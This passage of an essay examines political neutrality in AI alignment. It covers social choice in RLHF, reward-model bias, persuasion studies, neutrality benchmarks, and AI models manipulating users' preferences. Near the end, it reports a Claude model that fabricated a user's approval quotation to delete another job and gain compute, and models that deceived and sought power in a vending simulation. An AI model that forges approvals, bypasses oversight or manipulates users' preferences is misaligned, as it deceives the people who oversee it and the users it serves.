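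These are worst cases, and a typical group of users may lose much less. Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. Halpern and colleagues point out that with a single comparison from each person, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Under some assumptions, two comparisons each are enough. Developers could then pursue goals other than the highest average, such as avoiding answers that please half of the users at the expense of the rest, but they would have to choose among those goals.

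### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to see who gains and who loses. They describe each option by its features, such as the years of life a patient would gain from a kidney, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A system's *impact* is then a list of how much more of each feature its choices deliver than coin flips would:

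ψ = E[α · (p − 1/2)]

For each choice between two options, α is the difference in their features and p is the probability that the system picks the first. If θₙ lists person n's weights, that person's welfare is θₙ · ψ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system picks patients who gain two more years of life than patients picked by coin flip, but who have waited one year less. A person who gives a year of life a weight of 3 and a year of waiting a weight of 1 gains 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 from the system's choices. A person with the opposite weights gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, and so would be better off with coin flips. Total welfare still rises by 4, so a system that maximizes the total would make these choices despite the second person's loss.

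Because welfare is a simple product, a designer can maximize total welfare while requiring a minimum for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this requirement works by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

They also find that RLHF has the same average impact as a procedure that picks an annotator at random for each question and copies their choice. This is compatible with the Borda theorem, since both results come from matching predicted win rates to actual ones. If annotators always choose consistently and each has the same share of the labels on every question, the procedure becomes a random dictatorship. Using real choices from four areas, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship with equal chances would lose compared with the highest possible total:

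| Choice | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Which group to save in a trolley problem | 0.41 | 41.8% |

In a trolley problem, a vehicle is about to kill one group of people or another. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. These losses apply to RLHF only in the limiting case, and real annotators are less consistent than that case assumes. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9 percent of the time. The food data come from only 19 participants.

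Under RLHF, the random dictatorship, and even the system with the highest total welfare, some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data ended up worse off than they would have with coin flips. A floor prevented such losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences greatly reduced the welfare of others. A government could reasonably choose to protect those few people or not. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that settings like the floor "concentrate power in whoever sets them", and add that RLHF already contains similar choices, because developers decide whom to hire as annotators.

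### Unanimous preferences that training can reverse

The Borda theorem assumes that a reward model can give each answer any score. Then, if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Real reward models have to score answers nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features the answers share. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator.

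Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* how a reward model can get a comparison backwards even with one voter. Their voter cares more about a second feature than about the first, but the answers differ a great deal in the first feature and only slightly in the second. If the reward model's total weight is limited, it fits the data best by putting nearly all of that weight on the first feature, and it then reverses one of the voter's comparisons. When several voters disagree, their conflicting choices can limit the weights in a similar way.

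A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width can still fail to respect a unanimous preference, even with only three voters. They also show that a weighted sum respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. This case is idealized, but it suggests that developers could reduce the problem by balancing their data.

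Even with such data, the reward model may fail to follow a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it always should, because a change in support from 49 to 51 percent would then completely reverse the result, and a compromise might be better. Mathematics can help developers enforce a chosen condition, but people may disagree about which conditions are worth enforcing.

### Written constitutions and personalized models

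A developer might hope to avoid this by replacing the annotators' opinions with written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, uses a list of principles to guide the comparisons. One advantage is that citizens can read the principles and object to them, whereas few could identify the voting rule implicit in a loss function.

But principles conflict as people do, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each one as a voter. For the clinic question, "help patients get care nearby" supports one answer and "spend public money where it treats the most people" supports the other. Somebody has to decide how much each principle counts, or leave that decision to whoever applies them. Halpern and colleagues add that a constitution itself combines people's views about which principles to include. The choice moves from the annotators to those who write and interpret the constitution, who may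 be easier to identify and hold to account.

Personalized models avoid more of the conflict. If half of the users like only one answer and half like only another, any single policy satisfies people half of the time on average, but a system that knows which answer each user likes can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that can respond differently to different groups, including overlapping ones. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. On average, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, meaning it got about 93 percent of the welfare that the best single policy for that group would have provided. Under ordinary Nash learning, the distortion was 1.28, or about 78 percent of that welfare.

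The developers must name the groups before training starts, and the method helps little if group membership is unrelated to what people want. A ministry that grouped users by age might overlook a difference between villagers and city residents. People within each group can still disagree, so the voting rule matters there too. Halpern and colleagues also mention the worry that personalized answers will narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. This worry has led some researchers to call for limits on personalization, which somebody would have to set.

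Personalization also works only when each person can have their own result. A chatbot can give a villager and a city resident different answers about the clinic, but the ministry must still either close it or keep it open for both.

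## Political effects that nobody intended

Ministry officials who decide whether to close a clinic know they are making a political choice. Drawing a boundary on a map or buying a bond may also help one side of a political dispute, even though the task can seem purely technical and whoever does it may have no preference between the sides.

### Districts drawn without party data

In most American states, the legislature draws the districts that elect members of Congress, and the party in control often gerrymanders them, or draws them to its own advantage. One popular remedy is to have a computer draw compact districts with equal populations. Chen and Rodden (2011), in *Using Legislative Districting Simulations to Measure Electoral Bias in Legislatures*, tried this on Florida, where George W. Bush and Al Gore had practically tied in the 2000 presidential election. The computer joined neighboring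 precincts into districts without using any information about how people had voted. Based on the real votes cast in these districts, Republicans would have won about 60 percent of the seats with half of the vote.

The reason is where each party's voters live. For example, a state might have five districts of 100 voters each, and two parties with 250 supporters each. If the city district votes 90 to 10 for the City Party and the other four each vote 60 to 40 for the Country Party, the City Party wins one seat out of five, because it has far more votes than it needs in the city and slightly too few everywhere else. American Democrats are in a similar position. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, Chen and Rodden (2013) found this pattern in many states, and Rodden and Weighill add that its strength depends on the size and arrangement of a state's cities. The Center for American Progress, a liberal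 think tank, points out that the result can look much like a deliberate Republican gerrymander.

The computer's procedure is neutral in aim, since a program without party data can't try to help a party. It is also neutral between options in the voting theorists' sense, because if every Floridian switched parties, the seats would switch too. But its effects are not neutral if the baseline is a legislature in which a party with half the votes wins half the seats. Defenders of the procedure can correctly answer that voting by district was never supposed to guarantee proportional results, but that is an argument for a different baseline.

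A programmer could tell the computer to look for maps on which a party with half the votes wins half the seats. The computer would then need data on party support, and it would draw lines to change how well each party does. In a state like Florida, a map will seldom be neutral in both aim and effects.

Geography alone doesn't explain every map that favors one party. Lawyers defending Republican-drawn maps have argued that it explains the party's advantage in states such as Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, while some researchers attribute the whole advantage to gerrymandering. Simulated maps can help separate the two causes. If a real map favors one party more than nearly all the simulated maps do, where people live can't be the only reason.

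### The European Central Bank's "market neutral" purchases

The European Central Bank began buying corporate bonds in 2016 to make borrowing cheaper in the euro area. To avoid favoring particular firms, it bought bonds roughly in proportion to what was on the market, a principle known as market neutrality. Members of the European Parliament soon asked why it was buying the bonds of heavy polluters. According to *Legal nature of market neutrality in the euro area's monetary policy*, the Bank's staff always answered that purchases had to follow this principle.

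Carbon-intensive industries make up a large part of the corporate bond market, so the ECB ended up with a carbon-heavy portfolio when it bought bonds in proportion to that market, as OMFIF's *ECB market neutrality crumbling* (2021) explained. Suppose a power company has issued €8 billion of bonds, while a hotel chain with as many employees borrows only from its bank. A central bank that buys a tenth of every bond issue will hold €800 million of the power company's debt and none of the hotel chain's.

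The campaign group Positive Money Europe calculated that more than 63 percent of the ECB's corporate portfolio financed the most carbon-intensive sectors. *Decarbonising is Easy* found that the Bank's purchases over-represented such sectors relative to their share of jobs and economic activity, and argued that this may have implicitly subsidized them by lowering their borrowing costs.

The Bank did not intend to help polluters, and it applied the same rule to every eligible bond. Its policy was therefore neutral in aim and, if bonds are the unit of comparison, in treatment. Its effects were also fairly even when measured against the bond market, but they favored firms with high emissions when measured against the whole economy. In a speech published by the ECB (2021), Isabel Schnabel, a member of its executive board, noted that market neutrality took existing market structures "as given".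 She questioned whether the market was the right benchmark when firms don't bear the cost of their environmental damage. Sunstein had objected in much the same way to courts that used existing wages as their baseline.

OMFIF reported that central bankers had hesitated to question the principle because they feared for their independence. The fear was reasonable, since elected politicians might want more control over a central bank that chooses between industries. But few people had noticed that the principle also affected which industries could borrow cheaply.

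In July 2022 the Bank decided to favor companies that pollute less. The change covered about €30 billion of reinvestment a year, or some 10 percent of the corporate portfolio, according to Gulf Times' *ECB to adjust corporate bond holdings*. The following January, Schnabel argued that the Bank's climate measures were still insufficient (summarized in National Law Review's *ECB Board Member Proposes Intensification of Climate-Related Action*). The portfolio's carbon intensity fell by 38 percent between 2021 and 2024, according to ESG Today's *ECB Sets Goal to Reduce Emissions of €331 Billion Corporate Bond Portfolio*, though part of the fall may be due to companies cutting their own emissions. The Bank also set a target of 7 percent a year for further reductions.

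The new policy is no longer neutral in its aim, because the Bank now deliberately favors some firms over others. Its supporters can say that its effects are more even relative to the whole economy. They can also cite a financial reason, since the governor of the Banque de France had warned that climate change put the ECB's assets at risk.

### Reward models trained only on facts

Chatbot developers might hope to keep politics out of their systems by rewarding only truth. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They turned language models of three sizes into reward models by training them to score true statements above false ones. The training used four datasets: claims about Wikipedia entries, science questions, questions that tend to elicit false answers, and simple facts and falsehoods written by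 other AI models.

The 12 combinations of model size and collection then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The lean was modest and varied by topic. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, left-leaning statements about labor unions scored about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with that gap would prefer the left-leaning statement about 56 percent of the time. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored about 0.15 points higher, so a model would prefer them about 54 percent of the time. The models also slightly favored right-leaning statements on taxes.

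Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2 percent of one collection of training data and less than 1 percent of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also checked whether the models had picked up on style. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a model might score both lower. A simple model that saw only short runs of words reproduced the lean on the AI-written facts, but not on the other three collections. Something else must explain most of the lean, perhaps associations the models learned from their original training text.

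Later work also suggests that much of the lean appears after a model's original training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared three base models with the chatbots built from them. On a scale where strong Democrats averaged about −3, the base models were mostly near the center and the chatbots at about −2.75. But developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite as well as truthful, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the shift comes from rewarding truth.

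Fulay and colleagues' result may come from slanted data, if whoever assembled the facts preferred some subjects and phrasings to others. It may also arise because true statements are unevenly spread across party positions, so that any model that learns to recognize truth will agree with one side more often. The second explanation is plausible for climate change, where human activity is the main cause of recent warming and some politicians deny it. But it can't directly explain a lean on statements that are neither true nor false, such as one in the test set that the police should have more power. Many of the other statements mix facts with values, such as one that investment in clean energy will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations. Scoring factual claims and value judgments separately would help.

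Developers can correct slanted data by adding what is missing, but if one party's claims are true more often than another's, they could equalize the scores only by marking down true statements or marking up false ones. A reward model that did not do this would be neutral in its justification but not in its effects, and most people would probably prefer that. The imbalance need not be permanent, because parties adopt and drop factual claims over time.

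### When a system can change what people want

In the cases so far, people's preferences stayed the same while a procedure served some people better than others. A system that talks to people can also change their preferences. This is a problem if its objective is to satisfy those preferences, because it could succeed either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

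Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Ordinary models of an AI system's choices contain one reward function. Theirs contains several, one for each state of mind a person might be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another. If the system tries to satisfy people as they are at each moment, it maximizes

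U = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the system's action, and θₜ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θₜ is the score that the person would give the action in that state of mind.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and would give the first one a score of −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would give each later one 100. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 0. The system therefore converts him, even though the original Bob would be horrified.

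Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that the system could have instead:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | Converts him, given at least three steps | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Bob's at the end | Converts him, even with one step | Ignores the objections he had at the start |
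| Initial | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep a Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist from changing his mind |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can still reward unwanted influence in other cases |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
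| Myopic | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Bob the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to choose the correct Bob |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every Bob who could exist, none of whom may prefer inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

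The objective that uses Bob's initial preferences can still reward influence that people come to regret, even though it gives the system no credit for changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

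Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because clickbait pleases people immediately and disappoints them later. A longer view lets the system take the disappointment into account, but it also gives slower kinds of influence, such as Bob's conversion, time to work.

Only the privileged objective could avoid both unwanted influence and paralysis, and only if somebody has already decided which preferences are right. The two strictest objectives avoid that decision by comparing everything with a system that does nothing, so they favor the existing situation, as the penalty for gaining power did.

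Carroll and colleagues think their model could also represent a group whose combined preferences change. Suppose the health ministry scores the hospital system on how satisfied citizens are with local services, and lets it answer their questions about clinics. The system could satisfy the villagers by keeping their clinic open, but it might satisfy them more cheaply by convincing them that small clinics are dangerous. If only their final opinions count, the system will choose the cheaper method, whether or not small clinics are dangerous. If the system can do only what the villagers would approve of under every opinion they might hold, it may be unable to tell them anything that would change their minds, including accurate figures on surgical deaths.

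These examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count, and hope that AI systems can too.

### How much chatbots persuade people

The hospital system could exploit such an objective only if it could change many people's minds. Chatbots can do this fairly well when researchers tell them to and people agree to talk. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, for an average of nine minutes. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up on conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the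 effect remained a month later.

In the experiment, the researchers also made influence itself the goal by training a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most and using it to pick the replies. This added about 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models they tested. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Chatbots can also move people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathized with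 the cause.

All these participants were in paid studies where the chatbot's task was to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot, which for some of them had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36. In a vote on basic income, the two effects would be worth roughly 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

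The hidden arguments had few chances to persuade users. Four in ten of the users who were supposed to see them never did, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Those who did see them mostly saw only a passing mention. The users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

In all these experiments, somebody had told the model to persuade. The evidence on models without such an instruction is mixed. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 American voters before the 2024 presidential election. Most of them discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three chatbots, and Biden's lead among these participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Compared with a control group that wrote down its own thoughts instead, the chatbots raised people's average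 leaning toward Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Factual summaries may also influence political opinions. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's accounts of two historical events, including a 1919 general strike in Seattle, with Wikipedia's. Among about 1,900 participants, those who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries expressed more liberal opinions, according to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*. Karell described the effects as "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*.

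Aldahoul and colleagues found no persuasive effect from models that leaned to one side but had no instructions to argue for it. Their 1,523 participants had three-minute conversations with models about gun control, immigration, policing or taxes. Some models had instructions to argue for one side. Others were chosen because they leaned to one side on that topic, but were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. This second group moved people by −0.2 percentage points, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Telling a model to argue for a side added 10.6 points.

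This is the most direct test of whether a model's own lean persuades people, because the same models talked to people with and without the instruction. But three minutes is short, and small effects might build up over many conversations. On present evidence, a chatbot's lean can sometimes influence people without anyone intending it, but usually by much less than a deliberate attempt would.

A slant can also reach people who aren't discussing politics with a chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 1,506 participants a writing assistant set up to favor one side of a debate about social media, and those users' opinions shifted. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people's views moved toward the position of the summary above their search results. Researchers chose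 the slant in both studies, but the users had asked only for help with writing or searching.

### What scale and uniformity add

Every policy has unequal effects, including those made without AI. A human planner who drew compact districts would give Republicans the same advantage, and the ECB favored polluters without using an algorithm. So an unequal effect does not by itself show that an AI system is biased, or that a human official would do better.

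What AI can add is uniformity on a large scale. Suppose that 400 hospital managers each run their own waiting list. Each favors either city or village patients, typically by about ten days, and neither kind of favoritism is more common overall. If the managers' leanings are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out. The typical lean of the national average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ is the typical lean of one manager, n is the number of managers, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two managers' leanings. With σ = 10, n = 400 and ρ = 0, the answer is half a day. If all 400 hospitals use the same system, ρ is 1 and the answer is ten days. Human managers are not fully independent either, because they may have trained at the same schools or answer to the same minister. A correlation of only 0.25 would already give a lean of about five days.

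Good evidence shows that language models share political leanings. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 41 models with 60,000 American voters, and every model fell on the Democratic side of the scale. AI assistants may also push style and culture in a common direction. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which some AI assistants led people to write more similar essays and led Indian authors to describe their own festivals in more generic or exotic terms. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).

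The evidence that this produces much political influence is weaker. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, when only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. The shared influence may also be moderating. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries were generally less slanted than the news articles they summarized. But the moderation was uneven. On guns, the summaries moved 36 percent of left-leaning articles toward neutral, compared with 28 percent of right-leaning ones.

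A system that makes decisions doesn't have to persuade anybody, so its uniformity matters more. If the same program sets every waiting list, its ten-day lean affects every patient in the country, and a villager can't avoid it by going to a different hospital. On the other hand, auditors have only one program to examine, and once they find the lean, the ministry can correct it everywhere at once instead of having to change the minds of 400 managers.

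## Forms of neutrality that can be built and tested

Even an auditor examining a single program has to choose which standard of neutrality to test for, because "neutrality" covers several that conflict with one another. Researchers, AI companies and the United States government have each chosen standards, and some of these work fairly well for what they cover.

### Eight approximations

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) gives several reasons for the claim in its title. Any attempt at neutrality favors some values, such as tolerance, over others. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully confirm that an attempt has succeeded, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. People with opinions also wrote the text that language models are trained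 on and rated the models' answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so it could be balanced on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments differ in strength. The first shows that neutrality rests on values, which Patten accepts. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who share those values. The argument about the stronger side concerns effects, so it does not count against neutrality of aim. Neutrality is hard to confirm, but that does not make it impossible. Together, the arguments rule out a system that is neutral in every sense at once.

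Fisher and colleagues therefore take up Raz's point that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines the question | Users get no help, and a minority may fail to learn its rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Users get frustrated, and a fact such as the current budget can look like an endorsement |
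| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats similar questions alike, whoever asks | Users get generic answers |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leanings | Users see less of opposing views |
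| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different leanings | Most current models lean the same way, and some new ones may spread misinformation |

Some of these forms of neutrality are incompatible. If the health ministry's chatbot were uniformly neutral, it would tell a villager and a city resident the same thing about the village clinic. Under reflective neutrality, it might tell the villager that the clinic is vital and the city resident that the clinic wastes money.

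Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations four models used, all since replaced by newer ones. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99 percent of the time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in 21 percent of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually gave several sides even on questions about rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers had decided called for direct answers. The researchers had to decide which questions were open before they could run the test, and although many people would agree with their choice, a government that rejects some of those rights would call Claude's answers more neutral.

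### An answer that both camps accept

Researchers could get a single number for neutrality by asking people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard called *maximum equal approval*, under which the best answer has the highest approval rate that is equal across the sides. Stray adapted the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants accept the description of their own views.

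Suppose the ministry's chatbot has four possible answers about the clinic. The invented figures give the percentage of each camp that approves:

| Answer | Keep the clinic | Move its surgeons to the capital | Close it and cut taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Argues for moving the surgeons | 15 | 85 | 50 |
| 2. Gives the first two cases briefly | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| 3. Gives the first two cases with local figures | 70 | 60 | 20 |
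| 4. Gives all three cases | 50 | 50 | 45 |

With only the first two camps, a strict demand for equal rates favors answer 2, though both camps prefer answer 3. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, which suggests a better rule:

choose the answer a with the highest value of min_g p_g(a)

where p_g(a) is the share of camp g that approves of answer a, and min_g picks out the camp with the lowest share. This rule selects answer 3, which has a minimum of 60.

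If the people who want lower taxes count as a third camp, the minimums become 15, 15, 20 and 45, and answer 4 becomes the most neutral. The result therefore depends on who counts as a side. Stray calls choosing the sides perhaps the hardest part of the proposal. He would include positions that many people hold, or that have consequences for many people, and suspects that three to five groups may be the practical limit. A chatbot could normally leave out the case for a flat earth, but should include it for a user who believes it, or if a policy ever depended on the question.

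One attraction of the rule is that small camps count as much as large ones. Another is that splitting a camp into two identical halves doesn't change the result, whereas near-copies of an answer can change the result of a Borda count. But a camp that approves of almost nothing can determine the winner. Suppose a fourth camp gives answer 1 an approval of 10 percent and the other answers none. Answer 1 now has the highest minimum, so the rule selects a one-sided argument as the most neutral text. Camps could also learn to withhold approval from balanced answers to pull the result toward their side. Excluding small groups would help, as many parliaments exclude parties with less than a few percent of the vote, but someone would have to choose the cutoff.

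Even the best answer to a bitterly disputed question may please few people. Psychologists have found that partisans tend to see careful, balanced news stories as biased, and Stray thinks the best answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20 percent approval from each side. He would treat the two sides equally because the people who hold the views deserve equal respect, and he does not claim that their arguments are equally good.

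Stray also considers a simpler standard, that a chatbot should never change anyone's mind. Developers could train a model to meet it by measuring opinions before and after conversations. But the model would have to withhold good arguments, and might lie, to keep opinions where they started. Maximum equal approval allows an answer to persuade people, provided the other side agrees its own case received a fair hearing.

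### Paired prompts and bias scores

AI companies need tests they can run on every new model. Surveying each camp about thousands of answers would be slow, so the companies use language models as judges.

Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make opposing political requests, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model grades whether the two answers have comparable depth and quality. A model would do badly if it wrote a long defense of one position and a single sentence for the other. The grader also records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

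Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 percent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from requests to write humorous political stories or to convince the user of something. The refusal rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent, so the gain did not come from declining more requests. These scores are for the models without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives them in its own app, which include one to be even-handed.

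The method resembles swapping the bidders' names in a tender, and it measures what Patten calls neutrality of treatment. Swapping political positions is harder than swapping names because two requests can look symmetrical even when the evidence for the positions differs.

OpenAI scores each answer separately. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while one charged version says the country is being invaded. A GPT-5 model then looks for five faults:

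- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when several are legitimate;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote scored above zero. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

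For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to assess answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. The respondents saw nearly all of the leading models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. They saw OpenAI's models as among the furthest left. They perceived less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

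This result does not refute the companies' scores, which are mostly for later models and come from methods that measure different things. A model that argues both sides equally well on request can still lean one way when asked an open question, and Anthropic's paired prompts would not necessarily reveal that. But people can also perceive slant in an answer that is simply accurate. Many Democrats perceived slant too, which makes it harder to attribute the whole result to partisan irritation. A company could usefully publish both kinds of score, with people from several political camps as judges alongside its own models.

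### Even-handed models that seek power

If indifference to power made models politically neutral, models that seek power more should be less even-handed. Anthropic measures both traits, though it has no single score for power-seeking. In its automated audit, one AI model puts another through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a third rates the behavior on several dozen scales. The scales closest to power-seeking cover self-preservation, bypassing human approval, and probing the limits of the model's permissions without a reason.

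Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing to bypass approval than Opus 5, another recent Claude model, and slightly less inclined to probe its limits. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is overeager to finish its tasks, "rather than unconditionally seeking more control over its environment". In the terms used for the hospital system, it may be indifferent to power as an end but not as a means.

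One incident from Anthropic's internal use illustrates this. Fable 5.1 was running an experiment that needed more computing power, which it could get by deleting another job. The deletion required the user's explicit approval, so the model fabricated a quotation in which the user gave it. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The same model scored 98.3 percent for political even-handedness.

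Similarly, Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent on the political test, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists it among the models that showed deceptive and power-seeking behavior while running a simulated vending business. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 behaved better and that Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier models' behavior. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with different safeguards, scored 94.9 percent for even-handedness, almost the same as Opus 4.7.

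Conversely, a system can have a political leaning without being able to seek power. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts can't seek power because they only score text, but most of them favored left-leaning statements.

A handful of models is too few to show how closely the two traits are related. Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 and was also more even-handed, perhaps because training that improves a model's general conduct also makes it more even-handed. But the examples show that either trait can occur without the other, so a buyer who wants both has to test for each.

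### False balance and accuracy

A model could get a high score for even-handedness by defending a false claim as skillfully as a true one. Anthropic's grader compares depth and quality, and inaccuracy is not among the five faults OpenAI checks for. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which equal presentation makes a weak position look as credible as a strong one. If a chatbot gave equal space to doctors who recommend vaccinating children and to people who think vaccines cause autism, parents would end up with a worse understanding of the evidence.

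A chatbot should treat questions of fact and questions of value differently. Whether patients die more often after surgery at small clinics is a factual question, so the chatbot should report what the studies found, even if that helps one political camp. How much extra risk is worth accepting to spare villagers a day's drive is a question of value, so it can set out several answers. Developers could run an accuracy test alongside the political one and refuse to raise one score by lowering the other. Anthropic already measures factual accuracy separately, though on general knowledge instead of political claims.

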